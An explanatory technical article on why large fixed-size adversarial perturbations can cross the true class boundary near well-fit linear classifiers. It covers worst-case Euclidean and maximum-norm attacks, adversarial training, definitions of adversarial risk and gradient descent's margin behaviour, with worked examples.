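# Why large fixed-size adversarial perturbations flip labels near well-fit linear decision boundaries

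## Linear classifiers, distance to the boundary and perturbation size

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually small, chosen to make a machine-learning classifier give a wrong answer. The best-known cases are images. In 2014, Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem with pairs of pictures that looked the same to people but that neural networks put into different classes. A common defence is adversarial training, in which an algorithm perturbs each training example in the most damaging way it can find within a fixed limit, and the model is trained to give the perturbed version the original label.

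This defence assumes that the perturbed input still deserves its original label. The assumption is safe for changes too small to see, but a large enough change can turn a handwritten 3 into a 7, making the original label wrong. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, argued that this makes adversarial training with large perturbations harmful to models that are already nearly correct. They first made the argument for linear classifiers, where we can use school algebra to calculate how far a perturbation moves an input and when the model's answer changes.

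### The classifier and its loss

A linear classifier takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and computes a score:

f(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The entries of w are the weights, and the constant b is the bias. The two classes have labels y = +1 and y = −1, and the sign of the score is the predicted label. Inputs with a score of exactly zero form the decision boundary, where neither class is favored. The boundary is a line when inputs have two coordinates, a plane when they have three, and a hyperplane, the flat equivalent in higher dimensions, when they have more.

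The product y f(x) is positive when the model classifies the input correctly and negative when it doesn't, for either class. Logistic regression, the linear model in most of what follows, is trained to minimize the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y f(x))). An input with y f(x) = 3 has a loss of about 0.05, an input on the boundary has 0.69, and an input with y f(x) = −3 has 3.05. The loss falls as y f(x) rises but never reaches zero, so lowering y f(x) by any amount raises the loss.

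### Perturbation size and adversarial training

Limiting an attacker requires a way to measure the size of a change δ. The Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the ordinary length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single coordinate. The perturbation size ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in whichever norm applies.

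The same ε allows much larger perturbations in the maximum norm than in the Euclidean norm when there are many coordinates, because a change to d coordinates can have a Euclidean length up to √d times its maximum norm. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. A perturbation that changes every pixel by 0.25 has a maximum norm of 0.25 and a Euclidean length of 7.

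Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters (w and b in the linear case) and L for the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation with the highest loss for the current model. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. The input changes from x to x + δ, but the label stays y. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) wrote in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the method replaces a person who would label the new input with "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points".

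Solving the inner problem exactly for a neural network takes too much computation, so Mądry and colleagues approximate the solution with many small steps that follow the gradient of the loss. For a linear classifier, we can solve the problem exactly.

### When a perturbation crosses the boundary

The weight vector w is perpendicular to the decision boundary. If u and v both lie on the boundary, then w·u + b and w·v + b are both zero, so w·(u − v) = 0. The shortest way from any input to the boundary therefore runs along w. Let ŵ = w/‖w‖₂ be the vector of length 1 in that direction. Since w·ŵ = ‖w‖₂, a move of length t against ŵ changes the score to

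f(x − tŵ) = f(x) − t‖w‖₂

which is zero at t = f(x)/‖w‖₂. So the distance from x to the boundary is |f(x)|/‖w‖₂, and the signed distance, which is positive for a correctly classified input and negative otherwise, is y f(x)/‖w‖₂. Doubling w and b doubles every score and leaves the boundary, and all the distances, where they were. A high score by itself is therefore no sign that an input is safe.

An attacker with a Euclidean budget of ε wants to make y f(x + δ) = y f(x) + y w·δ as low as possible. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·δ can never exceed ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂ in absolute value, and it reaches that limit only when δ is parallel to w. The worst perturbed input is therefore

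x′ = x − εy w/‖w‖₂

and substituting it into the score gives y f(x′) = y f(x) − ε‖w‖₂. Dividing by ‖w‖₂ shows that the signed distance has fallen by exactly ε. It falls by ε for every input, near or far, right or wrong, which is why Galloway and colleagues describe adversarial training as shifting the data relative to the loss. A correctly classified input ends up on the wrong side when ε is larger than its distance to the boundary. A misclassified one moves deeper into the wrong side.

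In the maximum norm, the attacker may change each coordinate independently by up to ε. Coordinate i contributes y w_i δ_i to the change in y f(x), and this contribution is lowest, at −ε|w_i|, when δ_i = −εy sign(w_i). The full perturbation is −εy sign(w), with the sign taken coordinate by coordinate, and it lowers y f(x) by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The prediction changes when ε exceeds |f(x)|/‖w‖₁, which is the distance to the boundary in the maximum norm. Goodfellow and colleagues named this attack the fast gradient sign method. It is exact for logistic regression, but on a neural network it relies on treating the loss as linear near the input.

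In both calculations, the perturbation continues past the boundary if ε is large enough. Along the worst direction, y f(x) falls at a constant rate and the loss keeps rising, so the loss is always largest at the edge of the allowed region. An input at distance 0.1 from the boundary therefore moves by the full ε, as does an input at distance 10.

A minimal attack makes the smallest change that alters the label. For a linear classifier, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives this change as the projection of x onto the boundary, a step of −f(x)w/‖w‖₂². That step ends exactly on the boundary, so in practice the algorithm multiplies it by 1.02 to cross. The length of the minimal step depends on the input, whereas the worst-case step always has length ε.

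They also found an early sign that the difference matters for training. They trained neural networks that already classified well for five more passes, using only perturbed images. For one small network on MNIST, training on minimal perturbations lowered the test error from 1% to 0.8%. Training on fast gradient sign perturbations, with ε just large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images, raised it to 4.4%. When they kept the directions of the minimal perturbations but doubled or tripled their lengths, the networks became less robust. They suggested that this was because oversized perturbations "can really change the class of the digits", and showed a 1 that had turned into something like a 7.

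This evidence is only suggestive. The networks were not linear, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also thought that heavily perturbed images simply look unlike anything in the test set. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that a different network's MNIST test error fell from 0.94% to 0.84% with adversarial training, which used a mixture of clean and perturbed images from the start.

### An example in two dimensions

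A linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −10 gives the input x = (2, 3), whose label is +1, a score of 6 + 12 − 10 = 8. The weight vector has Euclidean length 5 and the absolute values of its entries add up to 7, so the input's distance from the boundary is 8/5 = 1.6 in the Euclidean norm and 8/7, or about 1.14, in the maximum norm.

| Perturbation | New input | Score | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
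| None | (2, 3) | 8 | +1 |
| Worst Euclidean, ε = 1 | (1.4, 2.2) | 3 | +1 |
| Minimal Euclidean, length 1.6 | (1.04, 1.72) | 0 | tie |
| Worst Euclidean, ε = 2 | (0.8, 1.4) | −2 | −1 |
| Worst maximum-norm, ε = 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | +1 |
| Worst maximum-norm, ε = 1.2 | (0.8, 1.8) | −0.4 | −1 |

With a Euclidean ε of 1, the signed distance drops from 1.6 to 0.6 and the predicted label stays the same. With ε = 2, the distance drops to −0.4, which flips the label, and the logistic loss rises from 0.0003 to 2.13. An ε of 1.2 is enough to flip the label in the maximum norm but not in the Euclidean norm, because the maximum norm allows both coordinates to move by 1.2, a Euclidean distance of about 1.7.

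### Why high dimension helps the attacker

In two dimensions, the attacker had to move the input a long way relative to its coordinates. Images need a much smaller change per coordinate, and Goodfellow and colleagues gave the standard explanation. If the input has n coordinates and the weights have an average absolute value of m, the worst perturbation of maximum norm ε changes the score by εmn. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. For example, if m is 0.1 and ε is 0.05, the score can shift by 0.01 with two coordinates and by 3.92 with the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The larger shift is enough to bring a logistic regression from 98% confidence down to even odds.

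Researchers had earlier guessed that adversarial examples arise from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a linear explanation instead, pointing out that a plain linear model has the same weakness. They trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of images without any attack (its clean error) and 99% under the worst perturbation of size ε = 0.25 in the maximum norm (its robust error).

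The number of dimensions alone does not determine whether a perturbation crosses the boundary, however, because crossing depends on the ratio |f(x)|/‖w‖₁, and the numerator can grow too. Suppose we copy every pixel of an image, give each copy the weight of the original and double b. The number of dimensions, the score and ‖w‖₁ all double, so the distance to the boundary in the maximum norm stays the same. A large number of coordinates helps the attacker when they carry weight but contribute little to the correct score.

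Galloway and colleagues set the starting weights of a logistic regression to the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, then trained it with weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights. On the same task and at the same ε of 0.25, its robust error was 59% instead of 99%, but its clean error rose to 4%. Both models take the same 784 pixels as input, so the difference in robust error comes from the weights.

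The linear explanation is less well supported for deep networks. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, described it as the generally accepted view. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its premise that a network is close to linear around an input. The test divided the straight path from an image to its adversarial version into pieces on which the network is exactly linear. It found many pieces, and fast gradient sign directions tended to cross more of them than random directions did. This counts against the explanation for deep networks but does not affect the algebra for linear classifiers.

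### Why random noise rarely crosses

An attacker who picks a direction at random is much less likely to flip the label. In the two-dimensional example, a random step of length 2 from the point (2, 3) crosses the boundary only if it points within about 37 degrees of the worst-case direction. This happens about one time in five, and the chance falls to nearly zero in high dimensions.

The only part of a random step that matters is its component along w. A step of length r spreads its squared length over d perpendicular directions, on average r²/d in each, so the typical component along w is about r/√d. To have a real chance of crossing a boundary at distance D, the noise needs a length of the order of D√d. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, turned this into a theorem. The probability that noise of length r crosses is at most

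2·exp(−D²d / 2r²)

In 784 dimensions, with the example's distance of 1.6 and step length of 2 unchanged, the bound on the probability that a random step crosses the boundary is less than 10⁻¹⁰⁸. The worst-case step of length 2 still always crosses it.

Their theorem also bounds how many times longer than the minimal adversarial perturbation noise can be before it changes the label more than a given small share of the time. For a share of 1% and 784 dimensions, this factor lies between roughly 8.6 and 19. Treating the noise's component along w as normally distributed, which is accurate in high dimension, gives a more precise estimate. Noise then changes the label 1% of the time when its length is about √d/2.33 times the distance to the boundary, which is 12 times for an MNIST image and 24 times for a 32 × 32 colour image with three values per pixel.

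Fawzi and colleagues measured the gap on real images scaled to a Euclidean length of 1, so the lengths below are fractions of the image's length. Their linear model was a support vector machine, a linear classifier that trains on a different loss. For handwritten 4s against 5s, the average minimal perturbation had length 0.08, and the noise that the model could withstand had length 0.97, about 12 times as much. For photographs of aeroplanes against cars, the lengths were 0.04 and 0.94, a factor of about 23. Both ratios agree well with the calculation.

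The same thing happens in the maximum norm. If the attacker moves every pixel up or down by ε at random, with equal probability, the changes to the score mostly cancel, and their sum typically has size ε‖w‖₂. The largest possible change is ε‖w‖₁, which is √d times larger when all the weights are equal in size. For the same reason, training on random noise gives little protection against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a neural network on images with random shifts of ±ε, and it still misclassified 86.2% of fast gradient sign examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the shifts. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

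Adversarial training uses worst-case perturbations because only those reliably test the model. Being worst-case also makes them harmful when they are too large, whereas random noise of the same size would leave nearly every input on its own side of the boundary.

### Predicted-label flips and true-label flips

All the crossings so far are predicted-label flips, in which the perturbation changes the class that the model assigns. The perturbed input may or may not actually belong to that new class. In a true-label flip, the perturbation changes the correct class by moving the input across the true boundary, which is the boundary of the best possible classifier for the data.

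A linear classifier can have zero clean error even though its boundary is far from the true one. Fawzi and colleagues give a toy example with 2 × 2 pixel images, where one class has a vertical line, the other has a horizontal line, and the vertical-line images are very slightly brighter overall. A linear classifier that adds up the brightness gets every image right. But when the brightness offset is 0.05 per pixel, each image is only 0.1 from that classifier's boundary, so an imperceptible dimming can change the prediction for a vertical-line image while the line stays vertical. If the line determines the true label, this perturbation flips the predicted label without flipping the true one. A classifier that responds to the line's direction changes its prediction only when the perturbation has a length of about 0.71, which is large enough to visibly alter the line.

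Researchers have not always kept the two apart. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions of a successful attack in the literature by what they compare the model's new answer with. Some compare it with the model's old answer, some with the true label of the original input, and some with the true label of the perturbed input. For an input that the model classified correctly at first, the definitions give these verdicts:

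| What the perturbation changes | Against the old answer | Against the original true label | Against the new true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither label | no error | no error | no error |
| Only the predicted label | error | error | error |
| Both labels | error | error | no error |
| Only the true label | no error | no error | error |

The definitions agree as long as the attacker's perturbations cannot change the true label, a condition that Diochnos and colleagues call truth proximity. This condition fails in the last two rows. Under the first two definitions, a model that correctly changes its prediction when a 3 is perturbed into a 7 counts as broken, while a model that still predicts 3 counts as robust. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the third definition for general use, but *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that it is difficult to apply because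 labels for the perturbed inputs are usually unavailable.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) proposed another fix, which counts a perturbation as adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as a human observer, gives the same label before and after it. They prove that accuracy and robustness do not conflict under this rule when the reference is the best possible classifier. Without the rule, the result holds only if the best classifier's label practically never changes within ε of an input, meaning that perturbations of that size practically never flip the true label.

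Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulate it, compares the model's answer with the original true label. Goodfellow and colleagues' 99% robust error was measured the same way, so we cannot tell from it how many of the 3s and 7s had changed class along with the prediction. This may hardly matter for a model whose boundary is far from the true one, as the toy images show, but it matters a great deal for a well-fit boundary, meaning one that nearly coincides with the true boundary.

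Galloway and colleagues claimed in 2018 that when a linear classifier's boundary is nearly perfect and the perturbation size ε is larger than an example's distance to it, the perturbed examples "literally belong to the opposite class", but keep their original labels in training. They concluded that adversarial training becomes more destructive as the model gets closer to a good solution.

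## Why a more accurate boundary lets perturbations change the true class

That claim came from the logistic regression for 3s and 7s, whose weights stay close to the average 3 minus the average 7. Using those weights to push an image towards the other class by up to 0.25 per pixel leaves a visible 3 in images of 7s and a visible 7 in images of 3s. Galloway and colleagues judged the results ambiguous even to humans. The images illustrate the claim but don't prove it. The model still classified the displayed images correctly, so they had moved towards the other class without crossing the model's boundary.

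Galloway and colleagues were responding to a suggestion by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy that adversarial training might stop having an effect once a model makes confident predictions. For a linear classifier and maximum-norm perturbations, adversarial training subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from y f(x) before computing the loss. The logistic loss is nearly flat where y f(x) is large, so the subtraction should barely change the loss there. However, y f(x) − ε‖w‖₁ equals ‖w‖₁(d − ε), where d is the example's signed maximum-norm distance from the boundary. If d is less than ε, the result is negative, and larger weights make it more negative. Confidence therefore cannot remove the penalty on examples within ε of the boundary. Galloway and colleagues acknowledged that most practical problems have no perfect boundary, but thought this simple case was enough to refute the suggestion.

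The claim about opposite classes was stated in a few sentences, without a derivation. It can be derived from the geometry of two hyperplanes, which also shows that the effect depends on the direction of the learned boundary and only indirectly on the model's accuracy.

### How far a step moves towards the true boundary

Suppose that the true boundary is a hyperplane too. Let u be the vector of length 1 perpendicular to it, pointing towards class +1, and let D be an input's signed distance to it, positive if the input is on the side that matches its label. The worst Euclidean perturbation is −εyŵ, where ŵ is the learned normal (the unit vector perpendicular to the learned boundary). This perturbation changes D by

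−ε(ŵ·u) = −ε cos θ

where θ is the angle between the learned and the true normal. The rest of the step, of length ε sin θ, runs parallel to the true boundary and does nothing to the true class. For a correctly classified input on the right side of both boundaries, this gives two conditions:

- the predicted label flips when ε is larger than the distance to the learned boundary;
- the true label flips when ε cos θ is larger than D.

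When the angle between the two normals is 60°, a step of length 2 moves the input 1 unit towards the true boundary and 1.73 units parallel to it. To change the true class of an input 1 unit from that boundary, the step must be longer than 5.8 at 80°, 2 at 60°, 1.15 at 30°, and 1 when the normals coincide.

A model with random weights starts with ŵ nearly perpendicular to u, typically at about 88° for MNIST images, so its worst-case perturbation is little better than random noise at changing the true class. Training normally turns ŵ towards u, so a worst-case perturbation of the same size moves the image further towards the other true class. When the model's boundary coincides with the true one, no perturbation can flip the predicted label without also flipping the true label.

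The bias b does not appear in the second condition. A model with the right weights and the wrong bias has a boundary parallel to the true one but offset from it, so it may misclassify many inputs. Its worst-case perturbations still move inputs towards the true boundary as efficiently as those of a perfect model. The number of true-label flips therefore grows with alignment, and it grows with accuracy only when the gain in accuracy comes from better alignment.

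Tanay and Griffin constructed a set of 100 × 100 pixel images on which a linear classifier is almost perfectly aligned. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. They trained a support vector machine, which gave weights near zero to the pixels in the left half and nearly equal weights to the pixels in the right half. Moving a black-sided image in the direction of these weights turned its right half grey at the boundary and then white, producing a real member of the other class. An image of either class lies about 35 from this boundary in the Euclidean norm and 0.5 in the maximum norm. Adversarial training with a maximum-norm ε of 0.8 would therefore teach the model to assign an image with a light grey right half to the black class.

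### Alignment in the maximum norm

The worst maximum-norm perturbation is −εy sign(w), which changes D by −ε u·sign(w). A coordinate on which u and w have the same sign moves the input towards the true boundary by ε|uᵢ|, and a coordinate on which they have opposite signs moves it away by the same amount. No perturbation of size ε can move it further than ε‖u‖₁, so the overlap

a = u·sign(w) / ‖u‖₁

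is the fraction of the greatest possible movement that the attack achieves. The true label flips when εa is larger than D/‖u‖₁, the input's distance to the true boundary in the maximum norm. The overlap thus takes the place of cos θ. If all the entries of u have the same size and w has the right sign on three quarters of them, the overlap is 0.5.

Only the signs of the weights matter for a maximum-norm attack, so the overlap can reach 1 while the learned boundary is still poor. For example, the true normal u = (0.8, 0.6) and the learned normal ŵ = (0.1, 0.995) are 47° apart. The Euclidean attack moves an input 0.68ε towards the true boundary, about two thirds of the distance it would with perfect alignment. The maximum-norm attack moves it 1.4ε, the most that any attack of that size can. Maximum-norm adversarial training can therefore generate as many true-label flips as it would with a perfect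 model, well before the learned boundary is accurate.

The sign attack also changes pixels that matter for neither the model's prediction nor the true class. Galloway and colleagues noted that it changes pixels near the image border by the full ε, although the model's weights there are close to zero. They tried an attack that scaled up the gradient and clipped it to ±ε, which left these pixels mostly unchanged. It produced almost the same error rate, 58.9% instead of 59.1%, with about an eighth less Euclidean distortion.

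### An example with two Gaussian classes

The formulas so far describe single inputs. To see how many inputs change class, we can use an example with two equally common classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions with variance 1 in every direction. The class means lie on opposite sides of the true boundary, each at distance 2 from it. The learned boundary passes through the midpoint between the means at an angle θ to the true boundary, and the attacker uses the worst Euclidean perturbation of size 1.5.

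Before the attack, the signed distances to the true boundary have a mean of 2. Those to the learned boundary have a mean of 2 cos θ, because only that part of the separation between the classes lies along ŵ. Both have a standard deviation of 1. The attack lowers the first mean by 1.5 cos θ and the second by 1.5. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, then

clean error = Φ(−2 cos θ)

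robust error = Φ(1.5 − 2 cos θ)

share beyond the true boundary after the attack = Φ(1.5 cos θ − 2)

The last column of the table gives the share of inputs counted in the robust error for which the model's answer matches the true class of the perturbed input. Calculating this share requires the joint distribution of the two distances, whose correlation is cos θ.

| Angle θ | Clean error | Robust error | Beyond the true boundary after the attack | Robust errors where the model gives the new true class |
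|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80° | 36% | 88% | 4% | 4% |
| 60° | 16% | 69% | 11% | 14% |
| 30° | 4% | 41% | 24% | 55% |
| 0° | 2% | 31% | 31% | 100% |

The classes overlap slightly, so 2.3% of inputs are beyond the true boundary before any perturbation. If we subtract these, the perturbations flip the true labels of about 2%, 8%, 22% and 29% of inputs.

As the model improves, robust error falls, but the share of perturbed training examples with the wrong label rises from 4% to 31%. At 80°, nearly all the robust errors are perturbed inputs that the model misclassifies. At 30°, more than half are correct answers that the scoring counts as wrong. At 0°, the robust errors are exactly the inputs beyond the true boundary, so even an optimal classifier has a robust error of 31%.

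The perturbation size matters as much as the angle. With ε = 0.1 instead of 1.5, perturbations based on the perfect boundary change the true label of only 0.6% of inputs, so copying the old labels to the perturbed inputs does very little damage.

### Which label the perturbed input should have

Whether the perfect classifier's 31% is an error rate at all depends on which definition of a successful attack applies. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, gave names to the two that use a true label. The ball around an input is the set of all points that the attacker can reach from it. If h(x) is the model's answer and c(x) the true class, then

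constant-in-the-ball risk = the share of inputs x whose ball contains a point z with h(z) ≠ c(x)

exact-in-the-ball risk = the share of inputs x whose ball contains a point z with h(z) ≠ c(z)

Adversarial training uses constant risk, while Diochnos and colleagues prefer exact risk. A model that agrees with the true class everywhere has zero exact risk at any perturbation size, but its constant risk is the share of inputs within ε of the true boundary.

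Under the constant definition, the true rule may not have the lowest risk. Gourdeau and colleagues study inputs that are strings of bits, where the attacker can flip a limited number of bits. Suppose the true class is positive when three particular bits are all 1, every string is equally likely, and the attacker may flip one bit. The attacker can change the true class of any string in which at least two of the three bits are 1, which is half of all strings. The true rule then has a constant risk of 50%, while a model that always predicts "negative" has a risk of 12.5%. The thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) proves that always predicting "negative" has a lower risk than the true rule for every rule of this kind, however many bits it uses.

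The same thing happens in the Gaussian example when ε exceeds 2, the distance from each class mean to the boundary. The perfect classifier then has a robust error above 50%, while a model that gives every input the same label has one of exactly 50%.

The constant definition can also make a bad model look robust. Diochnos and colleagues analyse learned rules that require too many bits to be 1. If the true rule requires two bits to be 1 and the learned rule requires those two and 18 others, an attacker needs 10 flips on average to change the model's prediction, but at most 3 on average to reach a string that the model gets wrong.

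Researchers still widely use the constant definition because the exact one requires labels for perturbed inputs, which they seldom have. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) builds its theory on the constant definition and calls any classifier that minimises adversarial risk under that definition an "adversarial Bayes classifier". In the Gaussian example with ε above 2, such a classifier would not be the most accurate on unperturbed inputs.

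By contrast, *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) uses the exact version because a considerable share of the inputs in its learning problems lie near the boundary. Galloway and colleagues' claim is about these inputs.

The exact definition has its own weakness, because it can assign a high risk even to a nearly perfect model. This happens because it counts any disagreement within the attacker's reach, however small. Suppose the learned boundary in the Gaussian example deviates from the true one by a thousandth of a degree. The model is then wrong only in a very thin wedge between the two hyperplanes, but this wedge runs along the whole boundary. An attacker with a budget of 1.5 can move almost any input within 1.5 of the boundary into the wedge, so the exact risk is still about 31%. It drops to zero only when the angle is exactly zero.

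Suggala and colleagues proposed counting only perturbations that keep the true class. Their rule also excludes inputs that the model misclassified before any perturbation, and treats them as ordinary errors. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) has the same restriction on the true class but counts an already misclassified input as a successful attack with a perturbation of zero. Under either rule, no perturbation counts against the true classifier. However, neither rule penalises a model for failing to follow a real change of class. If a perturbation turns a 3 into a 7 and the model still predicts 3, the perturbation does not count.

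### What the argument assumes

The derivation assumes that every perturbed input has a true class, determined by which side of a hyperplane it falls on. The Gaussian example guarantees this because both classes can produce inputs anywhere. But images occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and a large perturbation may produce something that is neither a 3 nor a 7. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions* excludes such inputs on the grounds that a classifier need not label them. Copying the old label onto a meaningless image may still harm training, but not because the image belongs to the opposite class. A later section discusses measuring how often perturbations of ordinary size move real images into another class.

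The argument also assumes that an accurate model is well aligned with the true boundary. This must hold in the Gaussian example, because the clean error depends only on θ. Tanay and Griffin showed that it can fail when the data vary little in some direction, since tilting the boundary along that direction changes few classifications. In one of their calculations, where the variance is 1 in one direction and a millionth in another, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° along the low-variance direction changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of inputs. A model tilted like this may be highly accurate and yet have worst-case perturbations that run almost parallel to the true boundary.

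Suggala and colleagues proved a related result for Gaussian classes that differ in only a few of many coordinates. They gave a linear classifier the right weights on those coordinates and tiny weights on all the others. If the class means are far enough apart, its clean error is within 2 percentage points of the lowest possible, but small maximum-norm perturbations that leave the true class unchanged make it misclassify at least 95% of inputs. The signs of the weights agree with the true normal wherever the true normal is not zero, so the overlap is 1. The perturbations are too small to reach the true boundary, but the many tiny weights bring the learned boundary close to the inputs. Adversarial training at a small ε therefore has real errors to correct here. Galloway and colleagues' claim applies to boundaries that nearly coincide with the true one, and low clean error alone does not show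 that a boundary does.

The Gaussian example shows that the most important assumption, that wrong labels make the boundary worse, does not always hold. With a perfect boundary and ε = 1.5, the attack moves each class mean from a distance of 2 to 0.5 from the boundary, leaving it on its own side. The same hyperplane still best separates the perturbed classes, even though 31% of the perturbed inputs have the wrong label. With unlimited data, adversarial training of a logistic regression would leave the direction of the weights unchanged and reduce their length from 4 to 1, making the model less confident. At ε = 2 the means meet, the best weights are zero, and the model gives every input even odds.

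This result relies on the symmetry of the two classes. For the general case, Suggala and colleagues use a combined loss, which is the ordinary loss plus λ times the extra loss that the attack causes. Minimising it with λ = 1 is standard adversarial training. They prove that if every best possible classifier has inputs within ε of its boundary, then none of them minimises the combined loss once λ is large enough.

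In an experiment on artificial data, the inputs lay in two squares of side 2, each at least 1 away from the true boundary. Each label had a 30% chance of being wrong, so no classifier could get below 30% error. Linear classifiers trained on 100,000 examples reached 30% error for every maximum-norm perturbation size ε up to 1. Above 1, perturbations could change an input's true class. Training then produced a worse boundary, with higher error, when λ, the weight on the attack, was large, but the error stayed at 30% when λ was small.

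## How distances to the boundary change during training

In the Gaussian example, the angle of the learned boundary determined the distances. The average signed distance rose from 0.35 at 80° to 2 at 0°. A point's distance to the boundary determines whether a perturbation of size ε flips its predicted label, and training does not always increase this distance. The smallest distance in a training set can grow while nearly all the others shrink.

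### Larger weights and higher confidence

Scaling up the weights and bias together leaves every distance to the boundary unchanged, but it moves the predicted probabilities closer to 0 or 1. Logistic regression converts the score f(x) into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))). If the weights and bias in the first two-dimensional example were a tenth as large, the input (2, 3) would have a score of 0.8 and a probability of 69%. With the original weights and bias, the score is 8 and the probability is 99.97%, and the logistic loss falls from 0.37 to 0.0003.

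Training can keep lowering the loss in this way if the data are linearly separable, meaning that some hyperplane has every training example on the correct side. Once the model has found such a hyperplane, longer weights always give a lower loss, so no finite weights minimise it. Gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, makes the weights grow without limit on separable data. The boundary moves only when the direction of the weights changes or when the bias changes relative to their length.

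Larger weights also make the model more confident in its mistakes. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the length of the last layer's weights grew from 13.6 to 27.5. The error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because the remaining mistakes added more to it. The loss can therefore rise on held-out data without the boundary getting worse, and fall on training data without the distances growing.

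### Why the smallest distance grows

The direction of the weights does change as they grow, and for linear classifiers Soudry and colleagues proved where it ends up. Suppose that the data are separable, the model has no bias, and gradient descent minimises the logistic loss with a small enough fixed step size. After t steps, the weights are

w(t) = v log t + r(t)

where v is the shortest vector for which y v·x is at least 1 on every training example. The remainder r(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets, so v log t eventually dominates and w(t) points in the direction of v.

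This direction gives the largest possible margin. Each training example is y v·x/‖v‖₂ from the boundary, which is at least 1/‖v‖₂, so the shortest v gives the largest minimum distance. A support vector machine that must classify every training example correctly finds the same boundary. Gradient descent approaches this boundary from any starting point, although the logistic loss has no explicit margin term.

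Training moves the boundary away from the nearest examples because they come to dominate the weight updates. When the scores are high, each example's effect on the updates is roughly proportional to e^(−y f(x)). An example with y f(x) = 5 has about 150 times the effect of one with y f(x) = 10. Doubling the weights turns these values into 10 and 20, and the ratio becomes about 22,000. Eventually, only the examples closest to the boundary noticeably affect its direction.

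The same exponential makes the process slow. If the nearest examples have a score of s, each step raises s by an amount proportional to e^(−s), so every further unit of score takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the last. After t steps, the score has grown roughly in proportion to log t. The training loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the gap between the current margin and the largest possible one shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t. Halving this gap requires squaring the number of steps. For example, going from a thousand steps to a million halves the gap, while the loss falls by a factor of a thousand.

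Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018) showed in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that 1/log t is the best convergence rate possible with a fixed step size for a broad family of losses. For the closely related exponential loss, they improved the rate to log(t)/√t by taking larger steps as the gradient shrinks.

How far the theorem applies depends on the data and the training method. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) points out that training data are very likely to be separable when inputs have far more dimensions than there are examples. MNIST has about 12,000 training images of 3s and 7s but only 784 pixels per image, so the number of dimensions alone does not guarantee separability. When the data are not separable, the loss can have a single finite minimum. Gradient descent then converges to that minimum, as *A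 Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) explains, and the weights stop growing.

Weight decay keeps the weights finite, and the boundary it produces generally does not have the largest margin. The optimiser also affects the margin. Soudry and colleagues trained a classifier on a small artificial dataset for two million epochs using Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. The resulting classifier labelled every training example correctly but did not reach the largest-margin boundary.

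### How most distances can shrink at the same time

The theorem is only about the smallest distance, and a simple example shows what can happen to the others. Suppose the true class depends only on the first coordinate, and the true boundary is the vertical axis. Class +1 has 99 training points at (5, 0) and one at (0, 0.1). Class −1 has 99 at (−5, 0) and one at (0, −0.1). The vertical axis is at distance 5 from the first 99 points in each class, but it passes through the remaining two points, so the learned boundary has to tilt to classify them correctly.

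The table tracks a logistic regression trained from zero weights by gradient descent with a step size of 0.1. The tilt is the angle between the learned and true boundaries.

| Steps | Tilt | Distance of the 198 ordinary points | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2° | 5.0 | 0.003 |
| 10,000 | 14° | 4.9 | 0.024 |
| 100,000 | 61° | 2.4 | 0.087 |
| 1,000,000 | 82° | 0.67 | 0.099 |
| 10,000,000 | 86° | 0.37 | 0.100 |
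| Limit | 89° | 0.10 | 0.10 |

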